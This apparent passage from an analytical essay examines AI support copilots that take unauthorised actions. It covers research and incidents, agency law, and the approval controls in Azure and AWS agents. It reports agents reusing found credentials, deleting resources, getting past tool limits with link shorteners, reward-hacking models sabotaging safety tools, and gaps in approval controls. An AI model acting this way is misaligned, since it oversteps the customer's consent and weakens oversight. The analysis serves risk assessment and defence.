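Unstated boundaries are the explanation with the best experimental support, because Qu and colleagues changed only the stated scope. Someone who asks a colleague to clear up a server assumes that the colleague knows which files the business needs, but an agent has to infer this from file names and any notes it finds. If a support ticket reads only "checkout slow, please fix", the agent has to infer nearly everything. Vague instructions seem to be only part of the explanation, though, because the effect in the main set was small and the evaluation jobs went down even though the researcher had given a warning.

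Pressure to finish is probably another cause. When the permitted route fails, an agent can stop and report the problem or look for another way. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds on nearly half of OpenAI's difficult or impossible tasks, though without a comparison to easy tasks, it is unclear how much of this behaviour the difficulty caused. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour outside a purpose-built test. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but they still matter for support copilots, which mostly deal with things that are already failing.

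An agent can also go beyond its task because it has the facts wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. A support copilot could make a similar error by mistaking a production system for a staging system. Because these were incidents rather than controlled experiments, they can't isolate the effect of the false belief. A proper test would vary what the agent believes and keep the task the same.

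False beliefs don't explain every case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals, and evidence from the model's internals that it represented those actions as transgressive. More information about the environment would not have prevented them.

An agent that can reach credentials can use them to take actions it has no authority to take. In one of Qu and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for a service to be deployed to staging. The agent searched the computer's command history, found a database password, copied it into a settings file and finished the deployment. Across the 30 tasks of this kind, the products overstepped in between 9.3% and 26.7% of runs. The PocketOS agent did something very similar with a token from an unrelated file. The benchmark shows that agents will use credentials they find,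 which they couldn't do if the credentials were out of reach. Many users give agents wide access, partly for convenience. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public misuse reports, which found that users often have to choose between giving agents unrestricted access to files and handling constant requests for approval.

The least settled explanation is training. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completed tasks. If the scoring checks only the result, the agent that took the old password gets full marks, and an agent that stopped to ask gets none. Over many rounds, this would favour agents that act without asking. Some indirect evidence suggests that rewards can have wide side effects. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a November 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). The experimental model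 also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, none of which it had been trained to do. But those behaviours are much more malicious than deleting an extra file, and the experiment did not test for overeager actions.

### From a rate to a number of incidents

Even a small rate per case can produce out-of-scope actions every year. If a copilot takes an out-of-scope action in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of at least one in *n* independent cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the retailer's copilot handles 240 cases a year and *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21% a year. If the provider has 50 clients like this one, it handles 12,000 cases a year and should expect about 12 out-of-scope actions. At the same rate, the 35,000 incidents that Microsoft counted in its own use would have included about 35 such actions.

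Anthropic's 0.01% is a share of completions, which are single outputs from the model, so the share of support cases affected could be higher. If a case takes 100 completions, up to about 1% of cases could be affected. The share would be lower if some cases had several problems each.

The benchmark percentages can't serve directly as *p* in this formula, mainly because every benchmark task contains a trap. The production rate depends on how often a trap comes up in real work, which the benchmark doesn't measure, multiplied by how often the agent falls for it. The average across all the combinations that Qu and colleagues tested was 10.8%. If one real case in 100 contained a comparable trap, the production rate would be about 0.1%. If one in ten did, it would be about 1.1%.

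Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off and internet access on, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. When Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, it found no incidents of similar or worse severity beyond the four described above. Most of those transcripts gave the model little opportunity for such actions, since only 9.2 million showed signs of internet access.

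Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let this shape a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, the published rates are too low.

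Other differences make agents look worse in the benchmark than they would in production. Its confirmation prompts were off, its rules flagged some runs that people found defensible, and its models are several releases old. But live systems hold far more valuable data than a test folder, and support cases can run much longer. There is no good reason to assume these differences cancel out.

A provider still needs to estimate what the actions will cost. Suppose one in 20 of its 12 yearly actions causes a loss as large as the retailer's $400,000. The expected loss is 12 × 1/20 × $400,000, or $240,000 a year, which is 8% of the $3 million that 50 clients pay in fees. If the cases are independent, the actual loss in most years would be zero or $400,000. They may not be independent, because all 50 clients rely on the same model and instructions, and one bad update could affect many of them in the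 same week.

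## Is an action unauthorised if the copilot had the access to do it?

It can be. A copilot's access shows that the customer's systems will accept its commands, but not that the customer agreed to any particular one. The question is confusing partly because engineers call a command authorised when the system accepts the credential behind it, whereas lawyers call an act authorised when someone entitled to agree to it has agreed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that today's technical protocols can prove technical authorisation, but can't establish what legal authority an agent acted under or whether anyone validly granted it.

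It helps to ask separately whether the system allowed an action, whether the copilot's instructions covered it, and whether the customer consented to it in law. The answers usually match, but any two can differ:

| Case | System allowed it | Instructions covered it | Customer consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's copilot deletes a disk that nobody mentioned | Yes | No | No |
| A provider tells its copilot to remove idle disks from every client's systems, which one client's contract forbids | Yes | Yes | No |
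| A provider tells its copilot to change nothing, but it clears temporary files, which the client's contract allows | Yes | No | Yes |
| An engineer wants a firewall rule restored, but the copilot has no operation for it | No | Yes | Yes |

The firewall case is real. It is the staged fault that the AWS agent could diagnose but not repair. The other three are invented.

Whether a copilot had authority depends only on the last column, because authority comes from the customer. A provider's standing instructions show what the provider wanted the copilot to do, and the customer may never have seen them. Kolt (2026), in an article on governing AI agents, quotes an older observation by the legal scholar Tamar Frankel that people who hold power on someone else's behalf can use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. A copilot's role in a cloud account can likewise be used for purposes the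 customer has not authorised.

### Is the copilot an agent in law?

Courts developed agency law to decide what one person has allowed another to do on their behalf. The person who gives the task is the principal, and the person who carries it out is the agent. In the United States, the standard statement of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't legislation, but courts often follow it. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two people who both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

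A copilot can't be an agent in this sense, even if engineers call it one. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that an agent must be a person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe obligations. A company or a child old enough to understand the task qualifies, but a computer program does not. The law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

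In practice, a provider therefore can't disown its copilot. An employer may escape liability for what an employee does on a "frolic" of their own. DeMott writes that a malfunctioning program is not comparable, even when it fails in ways its designer and user did not expect. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

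English law seems to be heading the same way. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published a non-binding statement on AI harms. The group expects existing contract and tort law to govern most cases, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability* (2026).

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to initiate actions or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. The term can mislead, since the official commentary describes such a program as a machine and a tool. The Act's section on attribution extends beyond contracts made by machines. It attributes an electronic record to a person if the record was that person's act, and the commentary includes acts done through an electronic agent. A copilot's delete command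 could therefore count as the act of the copilot's user, if the command relates to a business transaction.

The Act doesn't settle who the user is. A provider that chooses the model, writes the instructions and runs the copilot for its clients looks like the user. So does a customer that builds a copilot for its own systems. The hard case is a cloud company's ready-made agent, where the company designs the behaviour and the customer sets the role and turns on autonomous mode. Each could plausibly say the other was the user.

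### Why scholars still use agency rules

Some scholars would go further and treat sophisticated software as an agent. Kolt cites several of them and notes that the Restatement describes programs as instruments only "at present". One argument is that a business that uses a computer as it would a human agent should face the same legal consequences. Another proposal treats agency as a matter of degree, so the case for applying it grows with the software's autonomy.

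Simon Chesterman, also quoted by Kolt, objects that agency law would stop helping at the point where software becomes hardest to control, and this objection seems to me decisive. A principal is generally not liable when an agent exceeds its authority. With a human agent, the injured party can still sue the agent. If the retailer's copilot were an agent, the provider could say that the copilot had no authority to make the deletion, and the retailer would be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing.

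Most people who apply agency law to AI therefore borrow its questions without calling the software an agent. Kolt uses it to examine problems such as vague instructions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat it as a list of harms that engineers should design against. They argue that its usual sanctions can't work on software, which doesn't fear being sued or losing pay. But a developer can make software report what it has done, with little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can stay silent.

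The two approaches are compatible for a support copilot, because the copilot is a tool and the provider behind it is a company, which can be an agent. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) adds that an agent must act for the principal, under the principal's control and with a duty of loyalty. Some providers won't meet all of these conditions, and many contracts call the provider an independent contractor. But whatever the relationship is called, someone still has to work out what the customer agreed to, and agency law has the most developed tests for that.

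The tests need adjusting for copilots because they depend on what the agent reasonably believed and, as Kolt notes, nobody has a settled way to determine what an AI system "knows". A court could instead ask what a competent engineer at the provider would have believed after seeing the same ticket, logs and messages.

### What "fix the slow checkout" allows

An agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. This authority covers what the principal asked for (express authority) and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them (implied authority).

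Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, illustrates this with a request to fix a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need separate permission to turn a socket wrench anticlockwise, but isn't authorised to open a research laboratory to invent better brakes. Desai and Riedl give a less clear-cut example. An assistant has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority, because the job was urgent and nobody had mentioned price. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a version in which the principal sets a limit of $100. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and owes the extra $50, even though the payment went through.

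Open Casebook also describes a real case about an act that merely came up during a task. A lawyer whose job was tax and estate planning signed a client's hospital admission form, which included an agreement to arbitrate disputes. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to give up the client's right to go to court.

The instruction "Fix the slow checkout" clearly allows the copilot to read logs and test the database. It probably also allows a brief restart of one server, and perhaps a small amount of extra storage, which costs money but is easy to cancel. Deleting the disk is much harder to justify. It wasn't necessary, because extra storage would have solved the problem, and it wasn't a normal part of speeding up a website, because it permanently destroyed something the retailer had never mentioned. A competent engineer would have seen that the disk might hold the only copy of something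 and would have taken a few minutes to ask. Agency law sometimes requires an agent to ask when instructions are unclear.

The answer could change if the retailer had given broader instructions. If it had written "do whatever you need to, and don't wake us", the provider's authority would have been much wider. DeMott explains that a principal's general consent stays in force and can bind the principal to an act it would now rather refuse. If the retailer had asked for all unused disks to be deleted, the provider would have had authority to delete any disk that an engineer could reasonably have believed was unused. The dispute would then be about whether the copilot had checked carefully enough.

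But the copilot's belief about what the customer wants has to come from the customer. In an Open Casebook example, an assistant who buys the boss a $5 coffee because of a magazine article probably has no actual authority to do so. Similarly, a copilot's notes from another client's systems may suggest that disks with certain names are safe to delete, but they are not evidence of what this retailer wants.

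Under the Restatement, authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree to the action. For example, a retailer might let its copilot restart servers at night, then announce a sale that opens at midnight. If the copilot has access to the announcement, the provider would struggle to rely on the earlier permission to justify a restart that night.

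A broad mandate gives a provider less protection when the provider gains from the action. For example, a provider that charges a fixed fee and pays for extra storage itself saves money when its copilot deletes a disk. DeMott writes that a principal's consent to disloyal conduct must concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect, and that the agent must first disclose the important facts. A general instruction such as "do whatever you need to" would not count as consent to the deletion.

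### What the cloud host may assume

The company that hosts the retailer's systems sees only a delete command with a valid credential, not the ticket or the support contract. Apparent authority protects outsiders in this position. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone is acting with authority, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

DeMott describes two cases that show how much the principal's conduct has to convey. In the first, a man used a Recovery Express email address to buy scrap railway cars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost. The court said the address showed some connection with the company, but if an address were enough, even the night watchman could sign the company's contracts. In the second, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company told its agent to hire singers only if their pay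 was tied to the takings. The agent offered ordinary terms, which the company had to honour because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

The retailer's credential conveys more than an email address does, because the retailer gave it a role that includes deleting storage. The host therefore has a good argument that it was entitled to act on the command. Apparent authority may not be the right label for that argument, though, because a computer accepted the command and nobody at the host formed a belief about whether it was authorised. Blycha and colleagues, who propose a digital credential for AI agents, leave open whether presenting one could count as a statement by the principal. The host's argument does not help the provider, which knew what the retailer had asked for.

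### If the customer keeps the fix

A customer can also consent to an action afterwards. Agency law calls this ratification, and it gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The principal can ratify expressly or through conduct that reasonably implies acceptance. Under the Restatement, a principal who ratifies without knowing the important facts is generally not bound, and a principal can't ratify only the profitable part of a transaction.

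Suppose the copilot had moved the retailer's database to a larger plan at $900 a month, and the checkout had recovered. If the ticket listed the change and its price, and the retailer kept the plan for three months when it could easily have switched back, the retailer has very likely ratified the change. It can't keep the faster database and refuse to pay for it. If the ticket read only "resolved", the retailer didn't know what it was accepting. The same goes for anything else the copilot changed and left out of the ticket, such as a security check it switched off.

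A retailer that keeps one fix doesn't authorise the next by doing so. But if it sees ten similar upgrades and never objects, the provider can reasonably think it would accept an eleventh.

The deletion of the disk gave the retailer no benefit to keep. By restoring its data and reopening the checkout, the retailer limits its losses without approving the deletion. Under the Restatement, if a principal accepts an unauthorised act only to avoid a loss, the agent can't use that acceptance against the principal. So if the copilot had hired a specialist without authority, the retailer could pay the specialist to avoid delaying the recovery and still pursue the provider.

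### Does it matter that the copilot was trying to help?

An intent to help usually doesn't make a copilot's action authorised. Overeager actions are nearly always attempts to complete the user's task, so if helpful intent were enough, almost none of them would be unauthorised. Actual authority depends on what the customer wanted, as far as the provider could reasonably tell, and people often don't want help that puts their data at risk. Where purpose does matter, it can count against the provider, because an employer is more likely to be liable for an employee who was trying to do the job.

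Emergencies are different because English law recognises agency of necessity, which Blycha and colleagues describe as a narrow form of agency that does not depend on the principal's consent. Broadly, the person who steps in must have been unable to get instructions in time, and must have acted reasonably, in good faith and out of real necessity to protect the principal's interests. The leading case, *The Winson* (1982), concerned salvors who took wheat off a stranded ship and stored it in Manila. The House of Lords made the wheat's owner pay for the storage, although it relied mainly on the duties of someone looking after another's goods.

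The courts have applied these conditions strictly. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway sold a delayed load of tomatoes that was going bad. It had to compensate the owner because it could have contacted him first. *Sachs v Miklos* (1948) is even closer to the retailer's case. A man who was storing someone else's furniture wanted the space back, got no reply to his letters and sold the furniture. He was liable because wanting the space was not an emergency.

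The retailer's copilot also acted to get storage space, which was running short. A defence of necessity would fail, both because more storage was available and because the provider knew how to reach the retailer, which had just sent in a ticket.

The provider's argument might succeed on other facts. Suppose a runaway program is filling a database's disk, the database will stop in ten minutes, and neither of the customer's emergency contacts answers. Pausing the program would be a small, reversible step. Even then, the provider would be asking a court to extend rules made for ships, railways and stored goods.

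### Managing someone else's affairs in German law

Many civil-law countries have a more general rule for uninvited help, called *negotiorum gestio*. The standard example is a neighbour who repairs a burst pipe while the owner is away. Under sections 677 to 687 of the German Civil Code, the helper must act as the owner's interests require, taking account of the owner's actual or presumed wishes. If stepping in matches those interests and wishes, the helper can recover expenses. But a helper who should have realised that the owner would object is liable for the resulting damage, even if they did the work carefully.

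The rules on *negotiorum gestio* are for people who act without a mandate, but the provider has a contract. German lawyers disagree about how far the rules also cover someone who exceeds a mandate. Section 665 is often a better fit. It lets a person depart from instructions if the circumstances suggest that the principal would approve, but the person must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. *Negotiorum gestio* fits more naturally when a copilot finds a fault outside the provider's contract, for example if it is working on the checkout and finds that the warehouse system is about to fail.

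We can estimate the retailer's presumed wishes. Suppose that waiting half an hour for an answer would have cost $1,000 in lost sales, and that deleting the wrong disk would have cost $400,000. Deleting at once makes sense only if the chance that the disk is in use is below 1,000 ÷ 400,000, or 0.25%. The copilot knew only that the disk looked idle, which is far too little evidence to put the chance that low, so the retailer would have wanted it to ask.

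The provider's best argument under the German rules is section 680, which makes a helper averting imminent danger liable only for intent or gross negligence. A checkout about to run out of storage might count as being in imminent danger. But in 2019 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to apply this lighter standard to sports teachers who had allegedly failed to give proper first aid, partly because first aid was one of their duties. A provider paid to deal with outages would face the same objection.

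Section 681 would also be a problem because it requires the helper to notify the owner as soon as practicable and, unless delay is dangerous, to wait for a decision. To show compliance, a provider would need records of when its copilot contacted the customer and how long it waited. The retailer's copilot deleted the disk without sending a message.

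## How do current products limit a copilot, and what does a human approval settle?

A copilot that needed approval for changes would have asked the retailer before deleting the disk. Microsoft and AWS both sell copilots that can work this way, and both companies block some actions even if a person approves them. Their default settings differ, and a customer who sets up an agent in a hurry may never change them.

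### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent's permissions determine which resources it can reach, and its run mode determines whether it needs approval before changing them. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two permission levels. A Reader agent can view resources and search logs. A Privileged agent can also change resources in the resource groups (named collections of cloud resources) that the customer assigns to it.

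Even an agent at the Reader level can make some changes. Agents at both levels also get a role that lets them close alerts and change monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription, which may contain many resource groups. If an agent wrongly closes an alert, engineers may not learn that a system is failing, even though the agent did not change that system.

In review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for someone to press Approve or Deny. In autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. But according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, as it stood on 26 October 2026, the buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting an application. The agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval. A copilot in review mode could therefore email a client's staff to say their data is gone before anyone has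 checked.

Microsoft has published conflicting defaults. In March 2026, it listed Review as the default for incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a given type of incident. It also described the agent's global mode, which started at Review, as a limit that no plan could exceed. By 26 October, it listed Autonomous as the default for response plans and described the global mode as a fallback for plans with no mode of their own. New agents still start in Review, but a customer who knows only that could create a plan, leave its autonomy setting unchanged and get an agent that restarts production servers at night, provided the agent has Privileged access.

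In October Microsoft still recommended Review for production incidents, but response plans now default to the opposite. The recommendation and the default are documented on different sites, so the change is hard to date. A customer should check the setting on every plan.

If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to lend theirs, and the button then reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action". In May 2026, Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* described this loan as covering one operation. Microsoft's June account includes an exception for deep investigations, in which the agent reuses the administrator's token for every operation in the task. In autonomous mode, that one click may be the only human decision in the investigation. The administrator's access is also often much broader than the agent's.

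### Ways around the Approve button

Only an administrator of the agent can approve its actions. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer asks for a fix, the agent drafts it and a manager approves it. This separation is sensible, but the other controls can undo it.

People with the Author role can't approve even one restart, but they can write response plans. An author who leaves a plan in autonomous mode has in effect approved every change the agent later makes under it. Microsoft describes a limit on which mode ordinary users can choose when they create a scheduled task through the API, but it describes no similar limit for response plans.

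Customers can also set "allow", "ask" or "deny" rules for individual tools, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. Any user can add an "allow" rule for one conversation, and the agent then runs the tool immediately, even in review mode. As documented, a user who isn't permitted to approve actions can therefore remove the need for approval. Under an "ask" rule, the agent approves the action itself when it is in autonomous mode. To block an action in all cases, an administrator needs a global "deny" rule, which no "allow" rule can override. Microsoft's examples include rules against Azure and Kubernetes delete commands. Adding these would be prudent even though Microsoft already blocks deletions, since a copilot may have several ways to delete the same thing.

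Administrators can go further with hooks, which are checks that run before or after a tool call. For example, a hook could stop any command that contains a recursive file deletion. But Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* explains that if a hook crashes, the action goes ahead by default, though Microsoft recommends blocking the action when the hook is a security check. A hook can also override a global "deny" rule, and helper agents don't inherit the main agent's hooks. Microsoft warns that a list of forbidden commands catches only the spellings its author thought of. Customers can restrict Azure SRE Agent a great deal, but only if they understand how these controls interact.

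### AWS Ops Agent

AWS has fewer modes and more fixed limits. It calls the agent's changes "directed actions", meaning operations a person has explicitly asked the agent to perform. A customer enables them by registering a role for the agent and turning the feature on.

The ready-made role is very broad. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allows nearly every action on every resource, except in services that manage identities and accounts. But the agent never works with the whole role. As Takayama explains, each approval produces temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and the resources involved. AWS builds these credentials from its own list of supported actions, and the agent refuses some operations in any case. In set notation, the actions that can run are:

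(R ∩ L ∩ P) − G

Here R is what the role allows, L is AWS's list, P is what the operator has approved, and G is what the agent always refuses. "Operator" is AWS's name for the person who approves a proposed action. G includes deleting resources, because AWS thinks people should do this with their own credentials. It also includes changing the limits on the agent's own permissions and passing a role to another service that could then do things the agent can't.

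This arrangement limits the damage from mistakes. If the retailer had used the AWS agent with the ready-made role, the disk would have survived even if a tired engineer had approved the deletion. But the arrangement also sometimes prevents the agent from making a harmless repair, as with Takayama's firewall rule. A customer can make R smaller but can't add anything to L.

AWS's *Document history* shows that on 20 November 2026 it expanded these actions beyond its own cloud for GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty, with separate permissions for each connection. Temporary AWS credentials can't limit what happens in another company's system, so a customer should examine these permissions as closely as the AWS role. On 2 December, AWS added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back its changes.

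### Approval in advance

Another AWS product, AWS FinOps Agent, treats approval differently. It is in preview and helps customers manage their cloud spending, and it can create Jira tickets, comment on them and post to Slack. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* explains that the agent never needs approval to post to Slack. If a user asks for a ticket in a chat, the agent shows the details and waits for confirmation. It doesn't ask when a scheduled automation creates the ticket, because the user approved such actions when setting the automation up.

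Advance approval is fine for tickets and comments, where a mistake wastes some time and perhaps embarrasses someone. Azure's autonomous mode extends it to restarts and configuration changes, where it is much riskier. Someone approving a specific restart can see which server it affects and what else is happening, but someone who approves restarts in March for the rest of the year can't know that in November the agent will restart a server in the middle of a sale. Advance approval therefore shows that the customer was willing to allow a type of action, but it is weak evidence that they wanted a particular action at the time it was taken.

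### Which incidents would these limits stop?

The table assumes that both agents have broad roles and that the customer hasn't added any rules of its own.

| Action | Azure SRE Agent, review mode | Azure SRE Agent, autonomous mode | AWS Ops Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a disk | Blocked | Blocked | Refused |
| Restarts a busy live service | Asks first | Goes ahead | Asks first |
| Opens a database to the internet | Asks first | Goes ahead | Asks first, if the action is on AWS's list |
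| Uses a token it found to change another company's system | May go ahead | May go ahead | Depends on which sites the customer lets it reach |
| Gives bad advice that an engineer follows | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A flat refusal to delete would have helped in the DataTalks.Club case, where Grigorev was watching and let the destroy command run. It would also have prevented the deletion in the Cost Explorer case if it had applied to Kiro. But once the AWS operations agent passes a repair plan to Kiro, Kiro's permissions determine what changes can be made.

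The PocketOS deletion is harder to prevent this way because the agent sent its request to Railway, which isn't part of Azure or AWS. Azure's review mode doesn't cover requests to outside systems. AWS runs the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can contact only sites the customer has listed. That would help unless Railway was on the list.

Changes to settings are a bigger gap. In Qu and colleagues' benchmark, agents weakened settings and security checks much more often than they destroyed data. Neither cloud company could sensibly block every change to a setting, because many repairs are changes to settings. The main protection against harmful changes is a person reading the approval prompt, and Azure's autonomous mode removes that step.

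### Undo, backups and separate environments

Some bad changes will get through, so a customer also needs ways to limit the damage. The rollback steps that AWS provides are useful, but the agent that proposes the change also writes them. If the agent has misunderstood the system, it may also be wrong about how to restore it. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* advises engineers to make small changes, which take less time to recover from. If a copilot adds one server and checks the result, a mistake is easier to correct than if it rebuilds the whole environment.

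For deletions, a delay is often better than an approval prompt. With Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, nobody has to spot the mistake in advance. If the retailer's disk cost $80 a month, keeping it for two more days would have cost about $5, compared with a possible loss of $400,000. The delay also doesn't slow down the checkout repair unless the copilot needs that disk space immediately.

Backups should be somewhere the copilot's credentials don't work. An Azure customer can keep them in a resource group not assigned to the agent. This protection is easy to lose, because the agent automatically gets its usual roles in the group if the customer adds it later. An administrator who lends the agent their own credentials may also give it access to the backups while the loan lasts.

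*AWS DevOps Agent*, a guide on AWS's community site re:Post, advises customers not to share roles between separate production and staging workspaces. This stops a staging copilot from damaging the live database with its own credentials. But PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it found a production token, so customers also need to keep tokens out of the files and logs that a copilot reads.

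Microsoft isolates the agent by running its reasoning and its tools in separate computing environments, which limits how far a compromise of one part can spread. This doesn't protect the customer from a valid but foolish command, because valid commands are supposed to take effect outside the isolated environment.

### What an approval proves

AWS says every approval and action can be traced to the approving operator in CloudTrail, its log of requests made in a customer's account. The log shows that someone using that operator's login approved a request. If the customer later says nobody agreed to the change, the provider can produce a name and a time.

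A human approval doesn't show that the approver was entitled to agree. At a managed service provider, the approver may be a technician who works for the provider. The technician's click shows only what the provider wanted, and it counts as the client's consent only if the client let the technician decide. On Azure, whoever creates the agent automatically becomes its administrator, so the approver may just be the person who set it up.

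The scope of the approval can also be unclear. When an operator responds to a prompt, the message sent to the agent can include the text of the button they pressed. AWS's *ApprovalAction* gives "Approve Exact" and "Approve Broader" as examples. "Approve Broader" presumably covers more than the operation on the screen, but the reference doesn't define how much more. The button text is optional, and there is no field for the operator's reasons.

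An approval also doesn't prove that the approver knew the risk. *Recover from failed changes*, an older AWS paper kept for historical reference, tells organisations to accept the risk of an irreversible change when they approve it. That is reasonable only if the prompt describes the risk correctly. Microsoft's sample prompt for a restart does this well, with a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. But suppose the retailer's copilot had asked, "Delete unused volume to free space?" The volume was in use, so an engineer who pressed Approve would have put their name to the copilot's mistake without agreeing to delete a volume in use.

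A better prompt would include facts that the software takes directly from the live system, such as when something last wrote to the disk, which server it is attached to and when the latest backup was made. Cloudscape, AWS's design guide for cloud interfaces, recommends showing the exact name of each resource with a link to it, labelling the button with the action, such as "Delete", and asking for extra confirmation if the consequences are serious or irreversible.

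### Do approvers read what they approve?

Support staff who approve a copilot's proposals probably often don't check them carefully, although approval rates alone can't prove it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts, but most of those requests were presumably fine. If a support copilot oversteps in one case in 1,000, a perfect approver would still accept 99.9% of its proposals. To measure scrutiny, a provider would have to mix some bad proposals in with the good ones and count how many its staff reject.

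In a similar test using simulated flight, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid recommended something wrong, about 65% of the students' decisions followed it, even though their instruments gave the correct readings and they knew the instruments were fully reliable. This tendency to trust a machine over better evidence is called automation bias. Experienced engineers may well be more sceptical than students in a laboratory, but an engineer woken by an outage has less time than the students did and may have only the copilot's summary to go on.

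Bad proposals are also too rare to keep anyone alert. At one out-of-scope action per 1,000 cases, a retailer with 240 cases a year would see one about every four years. Meanwhile, the engineer would learn that approving is almost always right.

Microsoft suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the patterns that the customer always approves. The retailer's copilot would handle about 18 cases in four weeks. Even if the engineers checked all 18 carefully and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad proposals could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. If they barely looked, the trial mainly measured how willing they were to approve. Four weeks can show that the agent is useful, but a customer needs far more cases, or deliberate tests, to show that approval is unnecessary.

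More careful review is worthwhile if it focuses on the riskiest proposals. Suppose the technicians at the provider with 50 clients spend five minutes checking each of its 12,000 cases a year, and this catches six of the 12 out-of-scope actions. In the earlier example, one such action in 20 caused a $400,000 loss, an average of $20,000 per action. Catching six therefore saves $120,000 for 1,000 hours of checking, or $120 an hour, which may be about what an experienced engineer costs. If the provider could catch the same six by checking only the riskiest tenth of cases, it would save $1,200 per hour of checking.

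AWS similarly recommends that approval for changes to AI agents themselves be stricter when the risk is higher, because heavy approval processes slow down routine work and people bypass them in emergencies. For a support copilot, this could mean no approval prompt for adding a little storage, an ordinary prompt for a restart, and approval from a second person for anything that exposes or might destroy data.

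### Is the approver there to take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a complex system's failure can fall on the nearest person, even one with little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but here blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had a little over four minutes to understand a situation that the automation had masked until then.

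An approver can be in much the same position. In Microsoft's worked example, an engineer sees two buttons in the middle of the night, after the agent has finished its investigation. The engineer didn't choose the model, write its instructions or decide which evidence to show. If the restart goes badly, the log will still list the engineer as the approver. Amazon called the Cost Explorer interruption "user error", which shows how readily a company can blame the person involved, although the engineer's role in that case remains unclear.

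Still, a named approver is better than none, even if that person doesn't take all the blame. The approver may stop a bad change, and has a reason to read the prompt if they expect to answer for the decision. After an incident, the customer can ask the approver what they saw and believed, and their memory is better evidence than an apology generated by the agent.

So the approver should have to explain the decision, and be accountable for what the prompt showed and what a competent engineer could have checked in the time available. An engineer who approves a restart at noon despite a clear downtime warning has a lot to explain. An engineer who approves the deletion of an "unused" disk, with no sign that anything is writing to it, has much less to explain, and the provider should explain why the prompt was wrong. The approver also has to be free to refuse. If technicians get poor reviews for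 slowing down the queue, their approvals show little except the pressure to approve. Whether an approval also shifts the financial loss depends mostly on the contract.

### What the log has to record

To work out who decided what, someone who wasn't there needs to find:

- what the customer asked for, in its own words, and any limits it set
- the exact command, its target and its result
- what the prompt showed the approver, including any warnings and undo steps
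- who approved it, which organisation they work for, and how long they took
- whether the approval covered one operation or several
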